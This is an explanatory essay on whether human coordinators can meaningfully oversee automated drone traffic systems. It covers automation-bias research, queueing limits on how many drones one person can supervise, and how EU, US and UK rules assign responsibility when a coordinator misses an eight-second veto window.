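A new boundary can trap a drone even when all the data is right. Suppose a drone has four minutes of battery left and a closure turns its three-minute flight home into a six-minute detour. It can cross the closed area or land early at its emergency landing point. After a large closure, that point may not be free, because many drones may need to land at once and each operator chose its landing points separately. The prohibited moves in Loures and colleagues' system could have a similar effect if a blocked junction were the only way to a charging station. The researchers leave the handling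 of critically low batteries to future work.

Lifting a boundary too early is dangerous because the software then sends drones back into the area. A coordinator who expects an ambulance helicopter to leave the school in 15 minutes might set the geofence to expire after 20. If the patient takes longer to stabilise, the helicopter may take off among returning parcel drones. Under EASA's guidance, a closure with no end time lasts until further notice, which is safer for the helicopter but leaves the airspace closed if nobody remembers to lift it. The software could instead prompt the coordinator to confirm that the helicopter has gone, and keep the boundary in place until someone does.

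## Whether a coordinator can notice, understand and act in time

A prompt like that leaves forty drones waiting for one person to notice it, check that the helicopter has really gone and reply. The usual argument for partial authority assumes that people can do such things reliably. Software can take over routine traffic without weakening human oversight, the argument goes, because a person still handles the cases that matter. This rests on five premises:

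1. The coordinator becomes aware of the cases that need a person.
2. The coordinator understands them.
3. The coordinator has time to deal with them.
4. The coordinator's command has the intended effect.
5. The coordinator's authority matches their responsibility.

A clear map or a working override does not help a coordinator who misses the alert, so the first four premises must all hold for the coordinator to deal with a case successfully. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, the coordinator would succeed in only about 66 per cent. The fifth premise concerns who is accountable for the remaining cases.

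The fourth premise depends on equipment and software. It fails if the drone's radio has stopped working or the software refuses the order, however good the coordinator's decision was. The first three depend on the coordinator's attention, knowledge and speed. Psychologists have studied these human limits for decades in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories, but have studied them very little in drone traffic.

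### The case for leaving people out

The opposing view is that designers should leave the person out because a person adds delay and error. The argument about delay is strong for a single conflict between drones, where a coordinator may have about 20 seconds. The argument about error usually relies on accident statistics. The FAA's *Research Plan to Investigate Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) Human Factors Implications* (2021) reports the claim that highly automated aircraft would solve major safety problems because human error causes 80 to 90 per cent of aviation accidents.

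That figure covers only flights that ended in an accident, not those on which a person prevented one. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), cite data on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction and had to improvise. A coordinator might have to improvise for many drones at once, working from a map.

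A coordinator can also wrongly reverse good decisions. Suppose software makes 10,000 routing decisions, 10 of them dangerous. A coordinator who corrects half of the dangerous ones but reverses one in a thousand of the sound ones fixes 5 decisions and spoils about 10. The coordinator is still worth having if those reversals only delay a few parcels, but the software would be safer alone if they send drones into each other's paths.

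### Noticing

People who supervise reliable automation tend to check it less than they should, which researchers call complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the software's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses something because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows the software's advice despite other evidence against it.

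*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency and bias as effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Checking the automation less often frees time for the other work, and the drawback appears only when the automation fails.

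In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a desktop flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to catch. They caught about 33 per cent of these faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 per cent when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well either way. A traffic system that runs smoothly for months would resemble the constant condition, in which people caught fewer faults.

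In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students for automation bias in a simulated flight task. Some students had only their instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they knew the instruments were accurate.

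Both experiments tested laboratory volunteers on tasks unlike drone traffic management. But professionals are unlikely to be immune, since Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that experts become complacent too, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct advice, and distinguished missing advice from wrong advice. In drone traffic, advice is missing if two drones converge and no warning appears on the map, and wrong if the software proposes a detour through a helicopter's path. A coordinator can check a proposed detour, but without a warning would notice the converging drones only if already watching them.

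#### When most alerts are false

If designers set the software to raise alerts more readily, it misses fewer conflicts but produces more false alerts. Real conflicts are rare, so even accurate software can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 10,000 pairs of drones pass near each other in a day and 10 of those pairs are on course to come too close. If the software detects all 10 but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless pairs, the coordinator receives about 110 alerts, of which 100 are false.

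People who receive many false alerts may start to ignore real ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Evidence from conventional air traffic control is somewhat reassuring. In 2009, a team led by Christopher Wickens analysed 495 conflict alerts from American control centres, 45 per cent of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the team found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

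Those controllers were following the traffic themselves, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. Someone supervising several hundred drones would not know most of the flights before getting an alert about them. The controllers' record is therefore weak evidence of how a drone coordinator would handle the same share of false alerts.

#### Problems the software does not detect

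Making alerts more sensitive cannot help when the software's data is missing or wrong. For example, a crane may go up after the morning's obstacle scan, or a drone's receiver may give the wrong position.

The coordinator therefore needs other sources of information. In the Linköping scenario, Sam learns of the ambulance helicopter from the radio, not from an alert. A phone call from a hospital or a message from a police officer could provide the same information. A control room designed as if every important case arrived as an alert would have no one monitoring these other sources.

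#### Giving the coordinator something to do

The usual reply to the evidence on complacency is that supervisors lose attention because they have nothing to do, so designers should give them real decisions. In support, Neogi and colleagues, who write about air taxis and other vertical-takeoff aircraft, cite an older report's point that people are poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. Poor monitoring may therefore come from a badly designed job rather than a fixed human limit.

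*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some experimental support from a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also steered more accurately with either form of automation than with none.

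However, adding work can backfire, because complacency appears when manual tasks compete with supervision. Having to type up incident reports to stay alert, for example, draws a coordinator's attention away from the map. Choosing which of two crowded crossings to thin out would keep the coordinator's attention on the traffic. The weapons experiment gives one reason to expect such choices to help, but it involved a single decision by one pilot, not a whole shift supervising a city.

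### Understanding

An alert shows the coordinator that something is wrong, but rarely what led up to it. Suppose the software has spent ten minutes moving a dozen drones away from a rooftop with dangerous gusts. One of them then reports a low battery, and the coordinator sees an empty, direct route home across that rooftop and orders the drone to take it. Someone who had made the earlier decisions would know that the route was empty because of the gusts.

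The out-of-the-loop problem is that a person who has not been making the decisions lacks the knowledge to take over quickly and well. That knowledge, called situation awareness, includes what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Rebuilding it takes time, and the coordinator has the least time when something has just gone wrong.

Skills can fade too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the hard parts. The person gets little practice, then has to take over when conditions are unusual.

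Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A drone coordinator might remember how to draw a geofence but lose the ability to predict where the drones it displaces will go.

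#### Eighteen experiments

The best-known statistical evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. One system had a higher degree than another if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing an action.

Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

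| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | All experiments with data | Six experiments that crossed from information to action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | not given |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 | not given |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments comparing software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also helped choose or carry out actions. People who choose actions themselves apparently stay more aware of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved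 in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

On EASA's scale, the steep drop in a coordinator's understanding begins roughly between levels 1A and 1B, when the software starts to recommend detours as well as predict conflicts. The human has full authority at both levels, so a coordinator could lose some of the understanding needed to use that authority well while still holding all of it on EASA's scale.

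Only nine of the experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very few results. The rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, and the participants were students in all but four experiments.

#### The nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect, the prediction that operators handle automation failures worse when they have more automation. Expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator tested the plant's pressure relief system, either without automation or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and by the researchers' measure they had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded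 that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who carried out the meta-analysis, disagreed in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. They pointed out that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working, whereas their model covers cases where the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. More help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to manage.

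They had other objections too:

- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good days and bad ones.
- With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference.
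- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex systems from experimental data, because such systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is a fair warning against applying a laboratory result directly to a drone control room, but it also applies to the nuclear result. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether their model applies to complex workplaces is still an open question.

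In drone traffic, it matters a great deal what failed. If a drone's motor fails while the traffic system is working, more automation probably helps the coordinator, as it may have helped the nuclear crews. If the traffic system itself plans detours from a faulty wind forecast, the coordinator has to doubt the software that supplies the map, which is closer to the breakdowns in the meta-analysis. A coordinator would have to deal with both kinds of failure, possibly before knowing which kind had occurred.

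#### Explanations and failure training

If coordinators lack knowledge, software could supply it by explaining itself. According to NASA training slides, transparency supports situation awareness and so can reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. A test with drone pilots supports a more cautious conclusion.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones each over a wildfire. In half the trials, an assistant scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and recommended an action once the score reached 50. The pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. In the other trials, they had to spot the problem and choose a response by themselves.

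The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Awareness scores averaged 27.25 out of a possible 46 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, although individual scores ranged from 15 to 41. The pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant.

This was an exploratory study with few participants, and their workload was low even without help, which left little room for improvement. The scripted problems were a draining battery and bad weather. As in the nuclear study, the support system did not fail, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people catch bad advice. Explanations also take time to read, which coordinators may have when planning the evening's traffic but not when two drones are about to collide.

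Another response is to let people practise with automation that sometimes fails. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced failures in training checked the automation's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so their results may overstate how badly people trained this way would do. Training for drone coordinators would have to include faults that produce no alert, or it would teach them to respond to alerts but not to look for faults the system has not flagged.

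### Time

Even a coordinator who notices and understands every case may not reach each one soon enough. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can keep running the fan-out. A common estimate divides the time a machine can run unattended by the time the person must then spend on it, and adds one. If a drone runs unattended for 119 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 119 ÷ 1 + 1, or 120 drones.

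That estimate assumes that no two drones need help at once. Real requests would come at irregular times, so some would have to wait.

#### A queue of drones

Suppose one coordinator looks after 60 drones, and each drone needs help every two hours on average, for an average of 60 seconds. The coordinator would then spend an average of 30 minutes an hour handling 30 requests. A manager looking at that average might conclude that the coordinator could take on twice as many drones.

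Yet the average request would wait 60 seconds before the coordinator even looked at it. This is a standard result of queueing theory. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each one needs follows an exponential distribution, in which most take less than the average and a few take much longer. If *s* is the average time per request and *ρ* is the share of the coordinator's time that requests take up, then:

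mean wait = *s* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

If *s* is 60 seconds and *ρ* is 0.5, the mean wait is 60 seconds. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Drones | Share of the coordinator's time | Mean wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 20 seconds |
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 200 | 167% | No stable average |

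With 200 drones, 100 requests arrive each hour and the coordinator can handle only 60, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. Even with 60 drones, when the coordinator is idle half the time, about 30 per cent of requests wait longer than a minute and 4 per cent longer than five minutes. About 42 per cent would wait longer than the roughly 20 seconds available to settle a head-on conflict. A coordinator working through such a queue therefore cannot be the main protection against collisions.

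Adding a second coordinator cuts the mean wait from 60 seconds to 4 if the two share the same 60 drones and either can take any request. Each would be idle three-quarters of the time, which is expensive and makes it harder to stay attentive. The calculation assumes that they never both take the same request or each leave it to the other.

#### How many drones people have supervised

NASA has worked with industry on m:N operations, in which a small number of people (m) supervise a larger number of aircraft (N). The published tests involved far fewer drones than the queue example, and participants supervised their own fleet, not all the traffic in an area.

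Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. Dulchinos and colleagues also gave each pilot four drones, and workload stayed low in trials of about 15 minutes, though a whole shift might be harder. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person supervised three larger aircraft flying among conventional traffic. According to Aerospace America, NASA's Langley centre flew five real drones at the same time, but each had its own supervisor. Langley's researchers tested one person supervising several aircraft only in simulation.

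The number of drones may not be the best measure of a coordinator's workload. DroneLife reports that research discussed at a NASA working group meeting in July 2025 found that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA-funded project on safe ratios of people to drones, says in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* that the ratio depends on other factors and how they interact.

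In the queue example, time spent communicating can greatly increase waits. If the coordinator has to phone a drone company about each request, and the average request takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the mean wait with 60 drones rises from one minute to four and a half. At two minutes per request, the coordinator is fully occupied and the queue never stabilizes. An area coordinator would probably have to talk to more people than a company's own staff, including rival operators, helicopter pilots and the police.

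American delivery fleets have no common ratio of pilots to drones. ASSURE, a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA, notes that Part 107 prohibits one person from operating several aircraft at once. Companies need the FAA's permission for an exception, and the proposed Part 108 would allow as many aircraft as a person can safely manage. An approved ratio is also a poor guide to how many drones an area coordinator could handle, because a company can choose its routes, use one type of drone and ground its whole fleet in bad weather, while the coordinator would have to deal with whatever the companies flew.

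The proposed remedy is to cap the traffic. Limiting the coordinator in the example to 30 drones would cut the mean wait to 20 seconds. The cap should depend on how much help the drones need, because 30 drones in gusty wind could take more of the coordinator's time than 100 on a calm day. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, limiting the number of aircraft at each bottleneck made separation software much safer, but the simulations included no person whose waiting times could be measured.

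#### When every drone needs help at once

A jammed satellite navigation signal can affect many drones at once, which violates the queue calculation's assumption that drones get into trouble independently. If all 60 drones lose the signal and each needs a minute of individual attention, the average drone waits 29.5 minutes and the last waits 59. If every drone can stay safely in the air for 10 minutes, the coordinator can help only 10 of them in time, leaving the other 50 without help.

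A single command to the whole fleet would be much faster than commanding each drone separately. In one of Dulchinos and colleagues' scenarios, low visibility affected all four drones at once, and the pilot could use one action to order them all to land. The same approach could work for 60 drones if the coordinator recognised that the 60 alerts had a single cause. Software could help by grouping the alerts, although a wrong grouping might hide a drone with a different problem.

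When drones lose navigation, even a fleet-wide command is difficult because they can no longer determine their exact positions. The coordinator's map may be wrong too. An order to fly to a landing site could send drones into buildings or each other. The coordinator would have to take over when both the software and the usual means of checking it were unreliable.

Each drone therefore needs a default action that it can carry out without waiting for a person. None is safe in every case:

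- Hovering gives the coordinator time, but a drone without navigation may drift, and not every drone can hover.
- Landing straight down works over an empty field but not over a motorway.
- Returning to base requires a known position, and it brings many drones to the same place at the same time.

The right default depends on the drone, the place and the cause of the failure, so somebody has to choose it before the flight. A drone might hover after losing its radio link but descend slowly after losing navigation, on a route planned to avoid places where a descent would be dangerous. The coordinator could still override the default for a few drones, for example to keep one from landing in the path of an ambulance.

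NASA's wildfire simulation included commands to land or return to base, but a pilot had to give them, and the simulated drones still had position data, so it did not test defaults in a mass failure above a city. A traffic cap would not remove the need for defaults, because a coordinator could help every drone individually within those 10 minutes only if the cap were 10 drones.

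## Who is responsible when authority is shared

Suppose 60 drones lose navigation at once, the coordinator helps 10 of them in time, and one of the other 50 falls on a cyclist. The coordinator did as much as one person could, but may still be held responsible for the injury. The fifth premise of the argument for partial authority is that a coordinator's authority matches their responsibility. This depends mostly on how employers and lawmakers have defined the job, so the premise can be false before any drone flies.

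### Answerable without control

An authority–responsibility mismatch exists when someone has to answer for an outcome they cannot control. In the 1980s, David Woods, who studied how people work with complex machines, described this as a double bind in which the computer in effect makes the decision while a person remains responsible for it. A coordinator in this position can either check every decision, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save, or stop checking and answer for decisions nobody examined.

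*Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (2014), by Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, measures mismatches between who carries out an action and who is responsible for its result, by identifying both for each action in a piece of work. If the automation acts and a person is responsible, that person has to monitor the action, which adds work. The paper's other measures include workload and how often the automation interrupts people. The method is illustrated with simulated airliner arrivals, not drone traffic.

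Checking every route change could take up a drone coordinator's whole shift. Suppose the traffic system makes 300 changes an hour and the coordinator is responsible for all of them. At ten seconds each, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour, and at 360 changes they take the full hour. If the coordinator were responsible only for the 15 changes an hour that the system referred to them, checking would take two and a half minutes, but someone else would have to be responsible for the other 285.

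A count like this gives every mismatch the same weight, although a needless detour over a car park matters much less than one into a helicopter's path. Designers can still use it to find where somebody is responsible for more than they can check.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, she argues, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave too little weight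 to the systems they were working with.

Responsibility was less clear in a later case from automated driving. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

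This looks like a crumple zone, except that the operator had some control and used it badly. She had been watching a television show on a phone and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. The investigators blamed both her inattention and Uber's weak supervision of its operators, including its failure to guard against complacency, but only she went to court.

Even if Elish is right, there are reasons to name a responsible person. If nobody is named, the drone company can blame the service supplier, which can blame the software vendor, which can blame the weather data. A named person has a reason to refuse to start a shift with a broken alarm, and the standing to insist that someone fix it. This works best if the person can change the conditions that lead to accidents, such as how many drones one coordinator supervises or how long the software waits for an objection.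 That power usually belongs to a manager, not the coordinator at the screen.

Responsibility also includes different duties, and a coordinator can fairly have some without the others. For example, investigators can require a coordinator to explain what they saw and did without the coordinator facing punishment for it. European aviation law supports this separation through "just culture", the principle that front-line staff should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This principle encourages staff to report errors, but does not give them more time to prevent errors.

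### A drone, a helicopter and eight seconds

A hypothetical case shows how far existing and proposed rules settle these questions. A traffic system predicts a conflict between a parcel drone crossing a suburb and another drone. It plans a detour over a school, displays it on the coordinator's screen, and will send it to the parcel drone after eight seconds unless the coordinator objects. An ambulance helicopter is descending towards the school's playing field. The coordinator is dealing with another alert and does not object. The helicopter pilot swerves to avoid the drone and lands hard, injuring a paramedic.

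The coordinator works for the company that runs the traffic system and oversees several operators' drones. The software made the decision, and the coordinator could only veto it. In the earlier example of one coordinator with 60 drones and random requests for help, about 47 per cent of requests would wait longer than eight seconds before the coordinator looked at them. The time to veto could therefore run out before the coordinator saw the request almost half the time, even if the coordinator were idle for half the shift.

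| Question | European Union | United States, under the proposed rules | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the drone's route? | The service provider, at any stage of the flight | The operator, with help from its service supplier | The operator or its remote pilot |
| Who must keep the drone clear of the helicopter? | The operator and its remote pilot; the provider must also check for crewed traffic | The operator, unless the drone has right of way | The remote pilot |
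| Does the law define the coordinator's post? | No | Only for one operator's fleet | No |

### Europe gives the decision to a company

The European Commission's main U-space regulation gives the service provider, a certified company, the authority to change a route. The provider may change a flight's authorisation at any stage of the flight as long as it informs the operator, who must comply. The regulation does not mention a human coordinator. In the helicopter case, the eight-second veto was therefore the provider's internal arrangement, and any authority the coordinator had came from their employer.

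The provider had to keep checking the drone's authorisation against crewed traffic, and the operator had to act on traffic information to avoid any collision hazard. Under Europe's general drone rules, the remote pilot must also avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. If the drone flies autonomously, the operator must assign that task to someone or something.

These duties can conflict. The changed route leads towards the helicopter, and the operator must both follow the route and avoid the helicopter. The sensible reading is that avoiding a collision comes first, and that an operator that cannot keep within its authorisation must request a new one. But the regulation does not rank the duties, and an operator that receives the new route with the helicopter seconds away has no time to work out which comes first. Woods's double bind would then apply to the operator as much as to the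 coordinator.

An operator may also act as its own service provider. One company then has both the authority to change the route and the duty to avoid the helicopter, which removes the conflict between companies but doesn't help the coordinator, who still has only eight seconds.

#### Where the helicopter was

Who had to act depends on whether the school is in controlled airspace. In most controlled airspace, crewed aircraft may enter U-space only after a controller has closed the relevant part to drones. The European Commission's companion regulation also requires controllers to make sure service providers learn of the closure promptly. If the controller never closed the airspace around the school, or closed it without notifying the provider, much of the responsibility would shift to air traffic control.

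Outside controlled airspace, a helicopter pilot may enter U-space without a closure but must share the aircraft's position with service providers. The regulation's summary of services lists none that providers must give the pilot in return. The pilot supplies information that could prevent a collision but depends on the provider's software to use it. Police and search-and-rescue helicopters complicate this further because EU aviation law leaves national governments to regulate much of their flying.

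Service providers need arrangements to cover their liabilities before they can get a certificate. When one provider relies on another's services, their contract must also specify how they divide liability. These provisions help ensure that someone can compensate the paramedic. National law would mostly determine who has to pay, and whether the coordinator faces any personal penalty.

### The AI Act reaches aviation indirectly

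Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. An eight-second veto seems to fall short of this standard, and a provider would struggle to defend one that expired unseen almost half the time.

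However, the Act mostly leaves aviation to aviation law. Article 14 does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's basic aviation regulation. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when they write aviation rules, so they have considerable freedom to decide what a coordinator would get.

Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring that authority match responsibility, but the Act does not require aviation rules to take Article 26 into account. A future aviation rule could therefore require software to have an override button without requiring employers to give coordinators the authority to use it.

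The Act also fits ground-based traffic software poorly. Its aviation entry mentions uncrewed aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. A separate list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in road traffic management, but not in air traffic management. A lawyer could therefore dispute whether the system in the helicopter case counts as high-risk under either list.

EASA is developing the aviation rules. In November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, to adapt the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. EASA has so far addressed Level 3 in guidance.

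EASA describes the proposed Issue 03 of that guidance as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The next step is to consolidate the text. Neither the guidance nor a notice of proposed amendment is binding. A provider that gave its coordinators eight seconds to object could choose to follow EASA's advice, but for now neither document requires it to allow more time.

### America gives the posts to each operator

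The FAA's proposed Part 108 would move much of the responsibility for a flight from the remote pilot to the company. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the industry increasingly relies on technology for safety, partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could control the flight.

According to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, the operations supervisor's duties would extend to compliance and staff training, and flight coordinators would monitor flights and intervene if necessary.

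Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that each company with a certificate would appoint its own supervisor and flight coordinator, neither of whom would need an FAA pilot certificate. The supervisor's authority better matches the job's responsibility, since someone in charge of the whole operation can presumably hire staff, reduce the number of flights or refuse software that allows too little time for a veto. The flight coordinator can act only once a flight is in trouble.

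The flight coordinator also has limited ways to act. Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not fly the drones directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected because this would effectively rule out traditional piloting. In the helicopter case, a flight coordinator might be able to order the drone to hold or land, but could not manually steer it around the helicopter.

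#### The service supplier's part

Autonomy Global's *FAA Part 146* stresses that the UTM suppliers Part 146 would certify as automated data service providers are neither pilots nor operators. The coordinator in the helicopter case works for one of these suppliers and watches several operators' drones, so they fit neither of the two posts in Part 108. If they worked for the parcel company, they would be a flight coordinator with a recognised duty to monitor and intervene, but they would probably see only that company's drones.

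Under Part 108, the operator would still be the natural party to hold responsible for the flight, even though the detour came from its supplier. It would then have to show that the supplier gave it bad information or that the supplier's software sent the command. Pilots' groups have asked the FAA to close some of these gaps. AOPA, the American association for private aircraft owners and pilots, reports that a coalition wants audits of the service providers, rules against conflicts of interest and certification of key staff. A conflict could arise if a supplier also ran a delivery fleet and its software sent competitors' drones on detours more often than its own.

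The size of the operation also matters. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* proposes permits for lower-risk flights with limited fleets, which can include parcel delivery, and certificates for higher-risk ones. Certificate holders would have to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. That process ought to identify an eight-second veto window that coordinators routinely miss. A small parcel company with a permit would not face this requirement.

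Right-of-way rules could shift the blame again. If the helicopter's transmitter was off, the proposal might have required its pilot to give way, so the pilot might be the one who broke a rule. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the FAA found more than half of the original comments on its proposal concerned right of way.

The final rules, which AVweb reports are still under White House review, could change any of these answers. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, told attendees at an industry event to expect rules very close to the published proposal. If he is right, the United States will have rules for people who supervise drone fleets but still none for a person who supervises drone traffic.

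### Britain has only started to ask

The EU adopted its U-space regulations after Britain had left the European aviation system, so they do not apply in the UK. In June 2026, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, opened a consultation on UTM. In its announcement, reproduced in sUAS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation* (2026), the CAA presents "initial thoughts" on the system's architecture and regulation, which it describes as the first public indication of its plans. It invited comments from drone operators, UTM providers and suppliers of other data. The announcement does not mention a coordinator or any other human post.

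For now, the helicopter case would fall mainly under general aviation law. Britain kept the European drone rules that make the remote pilot responsible for avoiding crewed aircraft. The Air Navigation Order 2016 also makes it an offence for any person to endanger an aircraft recklessly or negligently. This offence could apply to a coordinator, even though no British rule defines the coordinator's job or gives them authority over a drone's route.

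A court would then have to decide what a reasonable coordinator could have done in eight seconds. Failing to object might look negligent if there was one alert on the screen and the helicopter was clearly marked, but it would look unavoidable if there were four alerts and the helicopter was unmarked. The employer's conduct would matter too, because it chose the length of the window and the number of drones, but the coordinator is easier to identify.

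### What the log would have to show

European service providers must keep recorded operational data for at least 30 days, and for longer if investigators need it. In the helicopter case, the system's log might show that the objection window opened at 14:03:10 and closed at 14:03:18 with no response. That entry fits at least three different accounts:

- The announcement never reached the screen because the connection had failed.
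- The announcement appeared, but the helicopter was missing from the map.
- The coordinator could see both, but was busy with another alert or was not paying attention.

In the first account, the fault lies in the display or its connection, and in the second it lies in the traffic data. A coordinator with eight minutes to object would have missed the danger in both cases. In the third, the coordinator may be at fault, or the employer may have given one person too much to watch.

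To tell these accounts apart, investigators would need a time-stamped record of what the screen showed, the other open alerts, the position data the software used and the software version. The European regulation requires providers to keep the operational data they record but does not specify that they must record the coordinator's screen. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but, like Article 14, applies to aviation only through rules that take it into account. The proposed American rules cover record-keeping, and British UTM requirements are still under consultation.

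A provider could record all of this without waiting for a law, although the evidence might show that its eight-second window was too short. An investigator with only the log entry would see that a person had the chance to object and did not.
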